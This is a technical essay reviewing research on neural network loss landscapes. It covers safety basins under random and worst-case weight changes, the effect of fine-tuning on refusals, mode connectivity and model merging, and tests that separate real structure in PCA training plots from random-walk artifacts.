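In one direction with loss ½hw², the region has width 2√(2ε/h). This width is proportional to ε^½, so the direction contributes ½ to the coefficient whatever its curvature h. A direction with loss w⁴ contributes ¼, and a completely flat one contributes nothing. An ordinary bowl in d dimensions therefore has a coefficient of d/2, and more degenerate solutions have lower coefficients. Rescaling multiplies the volume by a constant but doesn't change the exponent. In the two-weight ReLU network, the coefficient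 is ½ at all three solutions in the table.

Researchers can't measure this volume directly in a large network, so they estimate the coefficient by sampling. Starting from the trained weights, a sampler takes many small gradient steps with noise added, and a spring-like penalty keeps it nearby. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at the trained weights),

where n is the number of training examples and β controls how strongly the sampler favours low loss. The sampler can move in every direction in parameter space. It also follows gradients, so it can find a downward direction that random slices would almost certainly miss. If it moves to a lower loss, the estimate can even become negative, which is a sign that the starting point was not a minimum.

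The result depends on the sampler's settings. If the spring has strength γ, the weight's variance along a direction of curvature h is 1/(nβh + γ), so that direction contributes

½ × nβh/(nβh + γ).

With nβ = 1,000 and γ = 100, a curvature of 10 contributes 0.495, close to the ideal ½, but a curvature of 0.01 contributes only 0.045. Reducing the spring strength γ to 1 raises the latter contribution to 0.455. In a network with millions of gently curved directions, the choice of γ can therefore change the estimate greatly.

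The estimate also depends on step size. Large steps overshoot in steep directions, which inflates the estimate or makes the sampler diverge. With small steps, the sampler may not explore the flat directions before the run ends. Comparing checkpoints under identical settings is therefore safer than interpreting a single value, if the comparison also holds under other reasonable settings.

The learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, which links it to the expected error of a Bayesian average over many parameter settings. Ordinary training produces a single network, so that result doesn't automatically apply. The coefficient also doesn't measure fragility, because a direction contributes about ½ whether its curvature is 10 or 10,000.

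### Safety under random noise

Fragility is the main concern when the claim is about safety. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of a safety basin in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. They took four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters (LLaMA2, LLaMA3, Mistral and Vicuna) and moved each model's weights along random directions, scaled to match the size of each layer. They then gave the altered models 80 harmful requests and used a keyword search to count how many each one failed to refuse.

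All four models kept refusing harmful requests after small random changes to their weights, then abruptly stopped refusing after larger ones. The pattern held for several random directions and for other safety tests, and the models still wrote fluently after they stopped refusing. This is good evidence that refusals survive a moderate amount of random noise.

The floor of the basin is flat partly because of how safety was scored. Peng and colleagues scored each model's most likely response, so noise could make a refusal much less likely without changing the score, as long as refusing remained the most likely response. The loss can therefore vary even where the safety score is flat.

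Peng and colleagues turned the plots into a score called VISAGE, the average of 100 minus the percentage of harmful requests that succeed. They average over three random directions and changes of up to half the weights' length, leaving out points where every request succeeds. The score therefore measures the basin's depth more than its width. They say it also measures how risky a model will be after fine-tuning, but they base this on a comparison of only two models.

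| Model | VISAGE | Harmful requests that succeeded before fine-tuning | After the smallest harmful dataset | After the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 | 85.3 | 0.2% | 85.2% | 95.4% |
| Vicuna | 73.3 | 2.5% | 89.2% | 96.7% |

Even an arbitrary score has a 50% chance of ranking two models correctly, and the success rate before fine-tuning ranks these two the same way without any landscape. Both models became unsafe, so the higher score predicted at most a slightly smaller failure. Elsewhere, Peng and colleagues give Vicuna a score of 77.4 with its default system prompt, which suggests that the score is also somewhat noisy.

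They also conclude that a model stays safe as long as fine-tuning remains inside the basin. If the basin is defined as the region where the model refuses harmful requests, this is true by definition. The claim is informative only if someone first measures the basin along one set of directions and then uses it to predict what happens along another. The formal definition in *AsFT* (2025) uses two random directions, so it does not guarantee safety along the direction that fine-tuning will take.

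Peng and colleagues recognized that random directions capture almost none of the fine-tuning path, so they drew it by projecting the checkpoints onto the line between the initial and final weights. They still computed their VISAGE scores from random directions.

### Most directions and the worst direction

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, compared random directions with the most harmful direction they could find. They tested versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. Along random directions, which show what they call the most-case landscape, scores stayed nearly constant and then collapsed. Larger Qwen models had wider basins. The curve was smooth when they scored the likelihood of the correct text instead of counting right and wrong answers, which supports the view that the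 flatness comes partly from the scoring. They argue that scoring does not fully explain the basins, because the wording of answers changed inside them while the answers stayed correct.

The worst-case landscape follows the most damaging direction found by a gradient-based search. Along that direction, every model failed every test at the smallest change plotted.

Both results can be true because harmful directions may be extremely rare. Chen and colleagues report, with 99% confidence, that Qwen2.5-7B's safety forms a basin along more than 90% of directions. Even 99.999% would not rule out a harmful direction. In seven billion dimensions, the chance that a random direction has a cosine of at least 0.01 with a particular direction is below one in 10^150,000. Their 100,000 samples would almost certainly not include a direction that close to a particular harmful one.

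They also measured how far different kinds of training move Qwen2.5-7B.

| Change to the weights | Distance |
|---|---|
| Random noise at the stated edge of the basin | 251 |
| Official fine-tuning for the 1M version of the model | 152 |
| Fine-tuning on general instructions | 0.25 to 3.14 |
| Fine-tuning on harmful examples | 0.071 |

Chen and colleagues note that all these kinds of fine-tuning stay inside the basin. But their plots show safety collapsing quickly along the direction of harmful fine-tuning, so a distance below 251 is not enough to keep a model safe.

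The comparison is misleading because the noise is spread across seven billion weights. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 on each weight moves the model a total distance of 0.003 × √(7 billion) ≈ 251, but typically only 0.003 along any single direction chosen beforehand. Harmful fine-tuning moves it by 0.071 along one direction, about 24 times as far.

The mathematical guarantee in the paper reflects this difference. If a model scores 0.9 on average under the noise, then after fine-tuning moves its weights a distance s, its average score under the same noise is at least

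Φ(1.28 − s/0.003),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The guaranteed score falls to 0.5 at a distance of 0.0038 and to 0.02 at 0.01, which Chen and colleagues give as the size of the guaranteed region. At 0.071 it is practically zero. The guarantee covers every possible direction, but only for changes much smaller than those in their table.

The size of the basin is also uncertain. The paper reports the 90% result for noise of 0.01, but its raw data show a constant safety score only up to 0.001. The paper also gives the noise level for the guarantee as 0.003 in one place and 0.03 in another. These inconsistencies don't affect the contrast between random and selected directions, which is very large at any of these values.

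### Planes chosen with gradients

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, chose directions that matter more to the model's behaviour, using gradients on harmful and harmless text to construct two for each model. They measured the loss of LLaMA-3 8B on a 20 × 20 grid, using 32 text samples, before and after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions.

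The surface for harmful text seemed almost unchanged, with a "structural difference" of 1.46%, compared with 20.37% for general text. In several models, losses on individual harmful examples before and after fine-tuning also correlated at about 0.99. Bach and colleagues infer that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour to less influential parts of parameter space without erasing it.

However, the models had become much less safe.

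| Model | Correlation of losses on harmful text | Harmful responses before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.992 | 0.0% | 21.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.994 | 0.0% | 24.7% | 1.5% |

A correlation can stay high through such a change because it doesn't depend on the overall level of the loss. If fine-tuning lowered the loss on every harmful example by the same amount, the correlation would be exactly 1, even though the model would assign a higher probability to all of that text.

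The structural difference has a similar weakness. Bach and colleagues calculate it as

(1 − |correlation of the two surfaces' curvatures|) × 100%.

This measure also ignores the height and slope of the surfaces. Because it takes an absolute value, it would give a difference of 0% even if every valley became a peak of the same shape. A low value is therefore not evidence that the model still behaves safely.

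The restoration results are better evidence that ordinary fine-tuning leaves much of the safety behaviour recoverable. Bach and colleagues adjusted the fine-tuned weights to make harmful text less likely, using curvature information to limit the effect on useful text. Harmful responses fell sharply, while performance on the original task stayed close to the fine-tuned model's. But a repair can succeed even if fine-tuning has changed the landscape. Two competing methods also reduced harmful responses to zero in Llama-2.

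The repaired Qwen model had a VISAGE score of 56.1, compared with 21.1 for the fine-tuned one. Part of this gain came from the repaired model being safer before any noise was added. Attacking a model is a more direct test of its robustness to deliberate attack. On Llama-3.1 8B, an adversarial method succeeded 63.0% of the time after the repair, compared with 78.4% before it and 47.4% on the original model, so Bach and colleagues had restored only part of the lost resistance.

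### Damage along fine-tuning directions

Chen and colleagues propose that harmless fine-tuning damages a model no more than random noise does, because fine-tuning is meant to improve the model. They tested this on small language models with 127 million parameters, pretrained with different methods. They measured the loss on text like the pretraining data while adding noise or fine-tuning on new data. The fine-tuning column below is for C4, a collection of ordinary web text, and the sizes are the typical change per weight.

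| Pretraining method | Unchanged | Noise of 0.01 | Noise of 0.035 | Fine-tuning change of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.05 | 3.13 | 7.41 | 4.90 |
| Light continuous dropout (noise in the activations) | 3.06 | 3.10 | 4.97 | 6.73 |
| Strong SAM (trains against harmful weight changes) | 3.08 | 3.12 | 5.01 | 3.26 |
| GO (adds random noise to the weights) | 3.11 | 3.13 | 3.52 | 3.37 |

Fine-tuning did far more damage to the AdamW model than noise did, even though the change from fine-tuning was a hundredth of the size. The damage from noise is therefore not an upper limit on the damage from fine-tuning at the same distance, even when the noise moves the model much farther.

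Training for resistance to noise can still help. Chen and colleagues' method, GO, made the model much more resistant to noise and reduced forgetting during fine-tuning. But a model that resists noise doesn't always resist fine-tuning. The dropout and SAM models were about equally resistant to the larger noise, but after fine-tuning the dropout model's loss was 6.73 and the SAM model's was 3.26. Compared with AdamW, dropout made the model more resistant to noise but less resistant to fine-tuning.

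Chen and colleagues also plotted Qwen's scores along actual fine-tuning directions. The scores along the official fine-tuning direction looked much like those along a random one. The basin was narrower along the direction of general instruction data. Safety collapsed along the direction of harmful data, while the other abilities remained. In another test, they followed the gradient for writing insecure code, the task associated with emergent misalignment. The safety basin was much narrower in this direction than in the one for secure code, although general knowledge was equally stable in both.

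These plots are more relevant to fine-tuning than plots along random directions, but they still use straight lines. The insecure-code plot follows a gradient measured before any fine-tuning, and the real path may turn away from that direction after a few steps. A more reliable method is to fine-tune the model and test its behaviour at saved checkpoints, as *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* did. The result applies only to the datasets and training settings tested, since a different dataset can push the weights in a more harmful direction.

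## Claims about connected and separate solutions

A basin surrounds one trained model. Researchers also compare two models trained on the same task and ask whether they lie in one low-loss region or in two separate ones. A plot can easily give the wrong answer. Take a loss with two parameters,

L(x, y) = (x² + y² − 1)².

The loss (x² + y² − 1)² is zero everywhere on the circle x² + y² = 1, so (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are both solutions. On the straight line between them, the loss is (x² − 1)², which rises from 0 to 1 at the origin and then falls back to 0. A slice along this line therefore shows two basins separated by a barrier, although both belong to a single circular valley. A projection can also make distant solutions look identical. Projecting onto the x-axis puts (0, 1) and (0, −1) at the same point, although they lie on opposite sides of the valley.

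Researchers can avoid both mistakes by measuring the loss at points along an actual line or curve between the solutions, because each point is a complete setting of all the parameters. If the loss stays low at closely spaced points along the whole path, the solutions are connected by a low-loss path in the full parameter space. A high loss somewhere on a line rules out only that line, so showing that two solutions are separate would require ruling out every path between them.

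The toy loss is the squared error of a network with two hidden units that should output 1 for an input of 1. One unit multiplies its input by x twice and the other multiplies it by y twice, so the output is x² + y². Without the second unit, the only solutions are x = 1 and x = −1. Every path between them passes through x = 0, where the loss is 1, so the two solutions are separate. With the second unit, the circle x² + y² = 1 connects them, and the loss is zero everywhere on it.

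### Barrier height

The barrier between two models θ_A and θ_B is the highest loss on the straight line between them, minus the average of their own losses:

B = max L((1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B) − ½[L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)],

where the maximum is over α from 0 to 1. For (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in the toy loss, B is 1. Two models are mode-connected if some path between them has a barrier of about zero, and linearly mode-connected if the straight line does.

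*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) uses this formula with error rates and treats any barrier below two percentage points as zero. *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues, 2021) subtracts (1 − α)L(θ_A) + αL(θ_B) instead of the plain average. The two versions agree when both models have the same loss. If one model has a loss of 0, the other has a loss of 1 and the loss rises evenly between them, the first version gives a barrier of 0.5 and the second gives 0.

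### Curved paths between independent runs

In 2018, two groups found low-loss curves between networks trained from different random starting points. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, used paths with a single bend and trained the bend's position. At each step they picked a random point on the path and moved the bend in the direction that lowered the loss there. In the toy loss, a single bend at (0, 1.19) lowers the barrier between (1, 0) and (−1, 0) from 1 to 0.17, and more bends bring it closer to zero.

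For the image classifier VGG-16, the test error on the straight line between two CIFAR-10 solutions reached 90%, no better than guessing among ten classes. For two residual networks, it reached 80% and 66%. The training loss and test error were nearly constant along the trained paths.

Garipov and colleagues also plotted the loss of a ResNet-164 on three planes through the same two solutions. On the plane that also contained a third trained network, all three solutions looked isolated. Each of the other two planes contained a trained path, and there a low-loss corridor joined the original two solutions. All three plots are accurate, so the solutions looked isolated in the first only because of the choice of plane. The corridors are real because a path with one bend lies entirely within the plane through its two ends and its bend, so the plots show the true loss along it.

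Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (*Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, 2018) connected the two solutions with a longer chain of models. They moved each model to reduce its loss, but only at right angles to the chain, and inserted new models where the loss between neighbours was too high. Such a path does not generally fit in one plane, so they also plotted the loss along it. The table gives results for three of their networks, averaged over the paths.

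| Network and data | Training loss at the solutions | Highest training loss on the path | Rise in test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small one-layer convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 0.543 | 0.638 | 2.2 points |
| DenseNet-40-12, CIFAR-10 | 0.0008 | 0.0046 | 0.3 points |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 0.043 | 0.298 | 2.0 points |

Draxler and colleagues call the paths "essentially flat". That is fair compared with the loss of an untrained network, which is about 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100, but the ResNet-56's loss still rose sevenfold. The increases measured along these paths are upper limits, because a better search might find a path with lower loss.

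They explain the paths by spare capacity, much like the second unit in the toy network. If two hidden units have to exchange roles, a network without spare units makes mistakes during the exchange. A spare unit prevents these mistakes by filling the first unit's role while the first unit switches to the second's role. The second unit then takes over from the spare.

In *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021) went beyond the isolated curves found in earlier work and constructed low-loss regions of several dimensions that join many independently trained models.

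### Straight lines after a shared start

Straight low-loss lines are less common. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), researchers usually find them between models that shared the early part of training or whose parameters were aligned after training.

Frankle and colleagues trained a network for k steps, made two copies and finished training each with a different random order of the data. They then measured the error at 30 points on the line between the finished networks. When they copied the network at initialization, the error on the line rose to the level of random guessing for every network except the smallest, a digit classifier. When they copied it later in training, the rise in error shrank and eventually disappeared.

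| Network | Data | When the test-error barrier disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | After 1.5% of training |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | After 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | After 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | After 20% |

Frankle and colleagues gave both copies of the CIFAR-10 networks a full-length training run after the split, and the result did not change. This ruled out the possibility that the result arose only because copies that separate later have less time to move apart. Something about the network's state had changed early in training, and unlike a bend in a PCA plot, this change shows up in the error of actual networks. Its timing depends on the data used to measure it, because Inception-v3 still had a barrier on its training images at every split they tried.

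### Reordering the hidden units

Networks that do not share early training may have a barrier between them only because their hidden units are in a different order. Swapping the two units in the toy network exchanges x and y and leaves the output unchanged. The solutions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are therefore the same network with its units swapped, but the loss halfway between them is (¼ + ¼ − 1)² = ¼. If we reorder the second network's units to match the first's, the two points coincide and this barrier disappears.

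In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) count about 10^3,498 equivalent orderings of the hidden units in a network with three hidden layers of 512 units. Entezari and colleagues conjectured that, for wide enough networks, most solutions found by SGD would have no barrier between them after a suitable reordering. They proved this only for networks with one hidden layer at random initialization.

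Entezari and colleagues could not search every ordering of the units in trained networks, so they used more than 3,000 networks to compare the barriers between independent runs with the barriers between randomly reordered copies of a single run. The two kinds of barrier were similar, as the conjecture predicts. For deep networks this is weak evidence, because both kinds had reached a ceiling and would match whatever the cause. On CIFAR-10, they report barriers of about 0.90 for VGG-16 and ResNet-18, which is the error rate of guessing.

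Ainsworth and colleagues tested the conjecture more directly by searching for orderings that remove the barrier. Their fastest method takes seconds and reorders the second model's units one layer at a time to make its weights as similar as possible to the first's. It removed the barrier between digit classifiers and between very wide ResNet-20s trained on CIFAR-10. Barriers remained between ResNet-20s of standard width, and on ImageNet their methods reduced the barrier by 67%.

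Reordering may not fully explain these zero barriers. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that widening networks by itself makes linear connectivity much more likely, because the output of the averaged network approaches the combined output of the two originals. Ainsworth and colleagues point out that a failed search does not rule out a suitable ordering, which makes the conjecture practically impossible to disprove for realistic networks. However, they did construct artificial solutions that no reordering can connect linearly, so linear connectivity after reordering depends on which solutions SGD finds and not on the architecture alone.

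Ainsworth and colleagues argue that the loss landscape often contains nearly a single basin once we allow for reordering a network's hidden units. Low barriers between pairs of networks are not enough to establish this. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) notes that the evidence supports a suitable ordering for each pair, but not a single ordering of one network that connects it to all the others at once. Even if networks B and C each have a low-loss line to network A, the line between B and C can cross a barrier.

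### Aligning language models

Changes other than reordering units can also preserve a network's output. In the toy network, swapping the units turns (−1, 0) into (0, −1), which lowers its barrier with (1, 0) from 1 to ¼. Because the unit uses x twice, changing the sign of x also preserves the output. This turns (−1, 0) into (1, 0), which removes the barrier.

Transformers have many such symmetries, including the equivalent changes to attention matrices that da Silva and colleagues allowed for. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses these broader symmetries to reduce or eliminate barriers. Li and Shen applied the idea to much larger models in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026). They transformed both models without changing either one's output, and trained the transformations to lower the loss at random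 points on the line between the two models.

The table shows their results on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.

| Model pair | Barrier before alignment | Barrier after | Perplexity of the two models | Highest perplexity on the aligned line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | 0.18 | 13.2 and 13.0 | 15.7 |
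| Hugging Face 1.8B | 7.50 | 0.55 | 15.7 and 15.0 | 26.7 |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | 1.53 | 10.8 and 11.6 | 51.8 |

Alignment removed most of each barrier, so much of the original barrier came from the way the models' parameters were arranged. But Li and Shen trained the transformations on WikiText too, which probably makes the remaining barrier look smaller than it is. Perplexity along the aligned Pythia line dips to 9.7 one tenth of the way along, well below that of either original model, and to 9.8 near the other end. The transformations cannot improve the original models, but they can fit the models in between to Wikipedia text. Measured between the two dips, the barrier is 0.48 instead of 0.18.

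Performance fell more on other tests. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the original Pythia-1B scored 83.9% and the aligned, interpolated model scored 64.4%. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense on which guessing gives 50%, the score fell from 71.0% to 56.4%. The barrier for this pair on WikiText was only 0.23, and Li and Shen acknowledge that a low WikiText barrier does not guarantee performance on other tasks. These results also weaken their broader suggestion that large models are "symmetry-related representations", since two models can have a low barrier on one kind of text without being equivalent.

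### From initialization to solution

The straight line from a network's initial parameters to its final ones has a solution at only one end. Goodfellow and colleagues found that the loss usually falls smoothly along this line, which could suggest that training is easy. In Frankle's 2020 re-examination, the loss of larger image classifiers rarely rose much along the line, but it stayed high until close to the end. When the line started from an intermediate checkpoint instead, barriers soon appeared. Training had still reached the final network from those checkpoints, so the barriers had not blocked the route it took.

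James Lucas and colleagues (2021) showed that encouraging the weights to move far from initialization could break the smooth decrease. Tiffany Vlaar and Jonathan Frankle (2022) varied the data, initialization and architecture, and found that changes in the shape of the loss along the line did not match changes in test accuracy.

Networks whose loss curves have different shapes on the way to a solution can still perform equally well on new data. Suppose a network multiplies its input by the same weight s in every layer and should return the input unchanged. With k layers and an input of 1, the squared error is (sᵏ − 1)². On the line from s = 0.1 to the solution s = 1, the loss nine tenths of the way along is 0.03 with two layers and 0.72 with twenty. The loss falls steadily with two layers but has a long plateau with twenty. Both networks compute the same function at s = 1, so they perform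 equally well on new data.

### Connected models can use different cues

Two solutions may reach their answers in different ways even when they are connected. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, tested this by adding a small box to CIFAR-10 images, whose position indicated the correct class. Networks trained on these images relied on the box, while those trained on the ordinary images relied on the objects. To tell the two kinds of network apart, Lubana and colleagues moved the box to a random position, or replaced the image and kept the box.

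They found simple low-loss curves between the two kinds of network but did not find low-loss straight lines, even after reordering the units. They also argue from earlier theory that a large enough network always has a continuous low-loss path between two such solutions. A curved path is therefore almost no evidence that two models work in the same way, because we would expect to find one even if they worked differently.

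Straight paths between models are more informative than curved ones. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if no straight low-loss path joins two models, even after allowing for symmetries, the models must use different mechanisms. They say in their abstract that they demonstrate this, but they prove it only for a simplified network with one hidden layer and otherwise support it with experiments. The conjecture is also hard to apply, because failing to find a symmetry that aligns the two models does not prove that none exists.

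Two solutions connected by a straight line with no loss barrier can still use different mechanisms. Suppose a model predicts w₁s + w₂b, where s is +1 or −1 according to an object's shape and b is +1 or −1 according to its background. If shape and background always agree in training, every model with w₁ + w₂ = 1 has zero loss, so there is no barrier on the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). But the model at (1, 0) uses only shape and the model at (0, 1) uses only background, so they give opposite answers whenever shape and background disagree.

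Lubana and colleagues also took networks that relied on the box and fine-tuned them on images without it. At small and medium learning rates, the networks usually stayed linearly connected to their earlier versions and kept relying on the box. The researchers designed a method that creates a barrier on the straight line between the original and fine-tuned networks, and also trains the network to represent images similarly with or without the box. The table gives accuracies after fine-tuning on 2,500 clean images for networks first trained with the box in 60% of the images.

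| Method | No box | Correct box | Box in a random position | Random image, correct box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Their method | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.75% |

The two networks look almost equally good on images without the box, but the other columns show that only the first still relies on the box. This supports a link between barriers and mechanisms. The barrier alone was not enough, however, because both parts of the method were necessary. The method also worked less well in harder cases. On CIFAR-100 with the cue in 90% of the training images, the network still followed the cue in 46% of the images that Lubana and colleagues had randomized.

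Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found a similar link without planting a cue. They studied BERT language models fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the models started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the data and the initialization of the final layer. Some pairs still had high loss barriers between them, so starting from the same pretrained weights does not guarantee that a low-loss line connects two fine-tuned models.

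The models formed two clusters, with low barriers between models in the same cluster. Models in one cluster tended to classify a sentence as following from another if it used the same words, as in "The dog scared the cat" and "The dog was scared by the cat". Models in the other classified such pairs more accurately. Juneja and colleagues found that cluster membership predicted this behaviour far better than sharpness did, although they had calculated the clusters from the loss on ordinary examples. A search for better orderings of the units did not change the alignment, so differences in ordering are a less likely explanation for the barriers.

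Models in the better cluster tended to do worse on pairs designed to detect a reliance on grammatical phrases. The clusters also differed in accuracy on ordinary examples, so the barriers may partly reflect differences in general performance as well as strategy.

### What connection means for safety

The models along a low-loss path perform well on the data used to measure the loss, but they can differ in safety with almost no effect on that loss. If one model behaves dangerously on one prompt in 10,000, and this adds 5 to its loss on those prompts, its average loss rises by only 0.0005. Researchers treat much larger barriers as negligible.

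In Chen and colleagues' plots of Qwen along the direction of harmful fine-tuning, the model's safety collapsed while its other abilities remained. Tests of those other abilities would therefore find no barrier between a safe model and an unsafe one on that line.

Low loss limits a model's possible errors more tightly when it is measured on every possible input, which can be done for small arithmetic tasks but not for language models. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) joined independently trained models of addition modulo 97 by a path on which the loss over the full dataset stayed below 0.0015. If the loss is the usual cross-entropy, each wrong answer adds at least 0.69 to the total loss, so no model on the path can get more than about 20 of the 9,409 possible problems wrong.

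A loss barrier between two models does not show that they differ in safety. Reordering a chat model's hidden units produces a copy that responds identically to every prompt, but loss can rise sharply along the straight line between the copy's weights and the original's.

When someone merges two models, the merged model is a point on the line between them, so the line itself matters for safety. The merged model might comply with a dangerous request that both originals refuse, just as the interpolated Pythia model lost much of its ability to answer science questions. *Flat oceans* (2026), which studies small digit classifiers, measures the networks' outputs along the line separately from their loss. The corresponding measurement for a merged chat model would be its responses to harmful requests.

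## Tests that tell structure from artifact

Researchers can check a PCA plot with several tests, some of which need only the saved checkpoints, while others need access to the model and more computation. We can illustrate what each test can show by applying them all to one invented run. In this run, an image classifier with a million weights is trained for 1,000 steps using SGD without momentum, and a checkpoint is saved after each step. PC1 holds 90% of the variance, PC2 holds 4%, and the path forms a smooth arch.

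This run has the geometry of a random walk with a steady drift, so we know in advance what the tests should find. In each step, the drift is 7.7% as long as the random part. The losses and accuracies given later are made up.

PC1's 90% share means little until we know how the researcher processed the checkpoints. In a pure random walk, PC1's share is 61% with centring and about 81% without it, and averaging neighbouring checkpoints raises it further. The comparison walk therefore needs the same centring, spacing and averaging as the real run. Most of the geometric tests use the same small table of inner products δₛ·δₜ between steps, where δₜ = xₜ − xₜ₋₁. After computing this table, a researcher can generate thousands of artificial runs without loading the weights again.

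### Cosine content

Researchers who simulate proteins met the cosine problem before those who train networks. Berk Hess showed in 2000 that random diffusion gives cosine-shaped principal components, and the cosine content measures how closely a component matches the expected wave. GROMACS's *Covariance analysis*, part of the manual for a molecular simulation program, defines it as

cₖ = (2/T) · (∫ cos(πkt/T) pₖ(t) dt)² / ∫ pₖ(t)² dt,

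where pₖ(t) is the path's coordinate on component k at time t, and both integrals run from 0 to T. For saved checkpoints, sums replace the integrals. The result is the squared overlap between the component's time course and the matching cosine, so it lies between 0 and 1. For the leading components of a long, high-dimensional random walk, it is close to 1.

According to GROMACS, values close to 1 for the first few components mean that the largest movements come from random diffusion and not from the forces in the simulation. This doesn't carry over to training runs, because a steady drift also scores close to 1. Take a straight line, p(t) = t − ½, with T = 1. Its overlap integral with the first cosine is −2/π², and its own squared size is 1/12, so

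c₁ = 2 · (4/π⁴) / (1/12) = 96/π⁴ = 98.6%.

PC2 doesn't reliably separate structure from artifact either. Suppose a run moves at constant speed, in one direction for the first half of training and at right angles to it for the second. Its PC2 coordinate falls linearly and then rises linearly, which again gives a score of 96/π⁴, or 98.6%. A run with two real stages can therefore score 98.6% on both components. If the turn comes after a fifth of the run, PC1 still scores 98.6%, but PC2 drops to 44%. However, a low score doesn't prove real structure, because a random walk also departs from the standard cosines if its steps shrink or its checkpoints are unevenly spaced.

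A tutorial from the Max Planck Institute for Biophysical Chemistry concludes more cautiously that high cosine content means the simulation has not yet reached equilibrium, but that the direction of movement may still be meaningful. Palese (2015), in *Random Matrix Theory in molecular dynamics analysis*, likewise questioned whether short protein simulations with high cosine content are only noise.

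A high cosine content is a good reason to distrust apparent basins. *Decipher the Mechanisms of Protein Conformational Changes Induced by Nucleotide Binding* warns that energy maps drawn on such components show basins that are not real energy minima. These maps assign low energy to places where the simulation spends more time. A cosine changes slowly near its ends, so points crowd together there even if no energy minimum holds them. The study's own map used 27 selected angles in the protein, for which the first two components had cosine contents of only 0.11 and 0.16. In a training plot, checkpoints can crowd at the end of an arch for the same reason, even if the run has not settled anywhere.

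The invented run scores 99% on PC1 and 100% on PC2. The arch is therefore not evidence of stages or of a basin, but we can't yet say whether the run drifted.

### Net displacement

To detect a drift, we can compare how far the run travelled overall with the lengths of its steps:

R = ‖x_N − x₀‖² / Σ‖δₜ‖².

In a random walk the steps are independent, so their squared lengths add up to the squared distance travelled, on average, and R is about 1. If the noise is equally strong in a million directions, chance changes R by only about 0.1%. For N equal steps in a straight line, the distance is N times the step length and R = N. With a drift of length μ and noise of length σ,

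R ≈ (Nμ² + σ²)/(μ² + σ²).

A walk of 1,000 steps with a drift one tenth the size of the noise therefore has an R of about 11. The same drift raises PC1's share only from 61% to 93%, so the drift is much clearer in R.

Momentum also raises R, because it makes neighbouring steps point in similar directions. Without drift, R approaches (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) over a long run, where γ is the fraction of each step carried over to the next. For γ = 0.9, this limit is 19. With the settings of Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's ResNet, R would be about 120 over 1,500 steps, although the same momentum raises PC1's share only to about 68%.

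We can distinguish momentum from drift by keeping fewer checkpoints and recomputing R. In the invented run, R falls from 7 to 5.4 when we keep only every 50th checkpoint and treat the change between neighbours as one step. A walk with a momentum of 0.75 and no drift also starts at 7 but falls to about 1.1, because its steps stay correlated only briefly. The invented run therefore kept a direction for much longer than 50 steps.

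R can also be small when a run has plenty of structure. If a run returns to its starting point, R is zero. If a run has settled on a shell around a minimum, with a pull of 0.01 per step, R is about 0.1 over 1,000 steps. A value well below 1 is therefore also evidence against a free random walk.

### Surrogate runs

A surrogate is an artificial run that keeps some properties of the real one and randomizes the rest. Comparing the two shows whether the randomized properties matter.

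To make a random-sign surrogate, we multiply each real step by +1 or −1 at random and add the steps up again. Every step keeps its length, its place in time and the line along which it points, so the surrogate keeps any falling learning rate, uneven checkpoint spacing or concentration of the noise in a few directions. It loses the drift and the tendency of neighbouring steps to point the same way, so comparing it with the real run isolates consistency of direction. R averages exactly 1 over such surrogates, whatever the step sizes, because the products of different steps average to zero.

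A shuffled surrogate keeps the signs of the steps but changes their order. It ends at the same point as the real run, so R and the drift stay the same, and any difference between them comes from the order of the steps. In the run with two equal stages at right angles, PC2 holds 20% of the variance. If that run has 100 steps, shuffling reduces PC2's share to about 1%, because mixing the two kinds of step makes the path almost straight.

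In the invented run, giving each step a random sign lowers PC1's share of the variance from 90% to 61%, while shuffling the order of the steps leaves it at 90%. The excess over a random walk therefore comes from a persistent direction in the steps, and PC1's share is no evidence that their order mattered.

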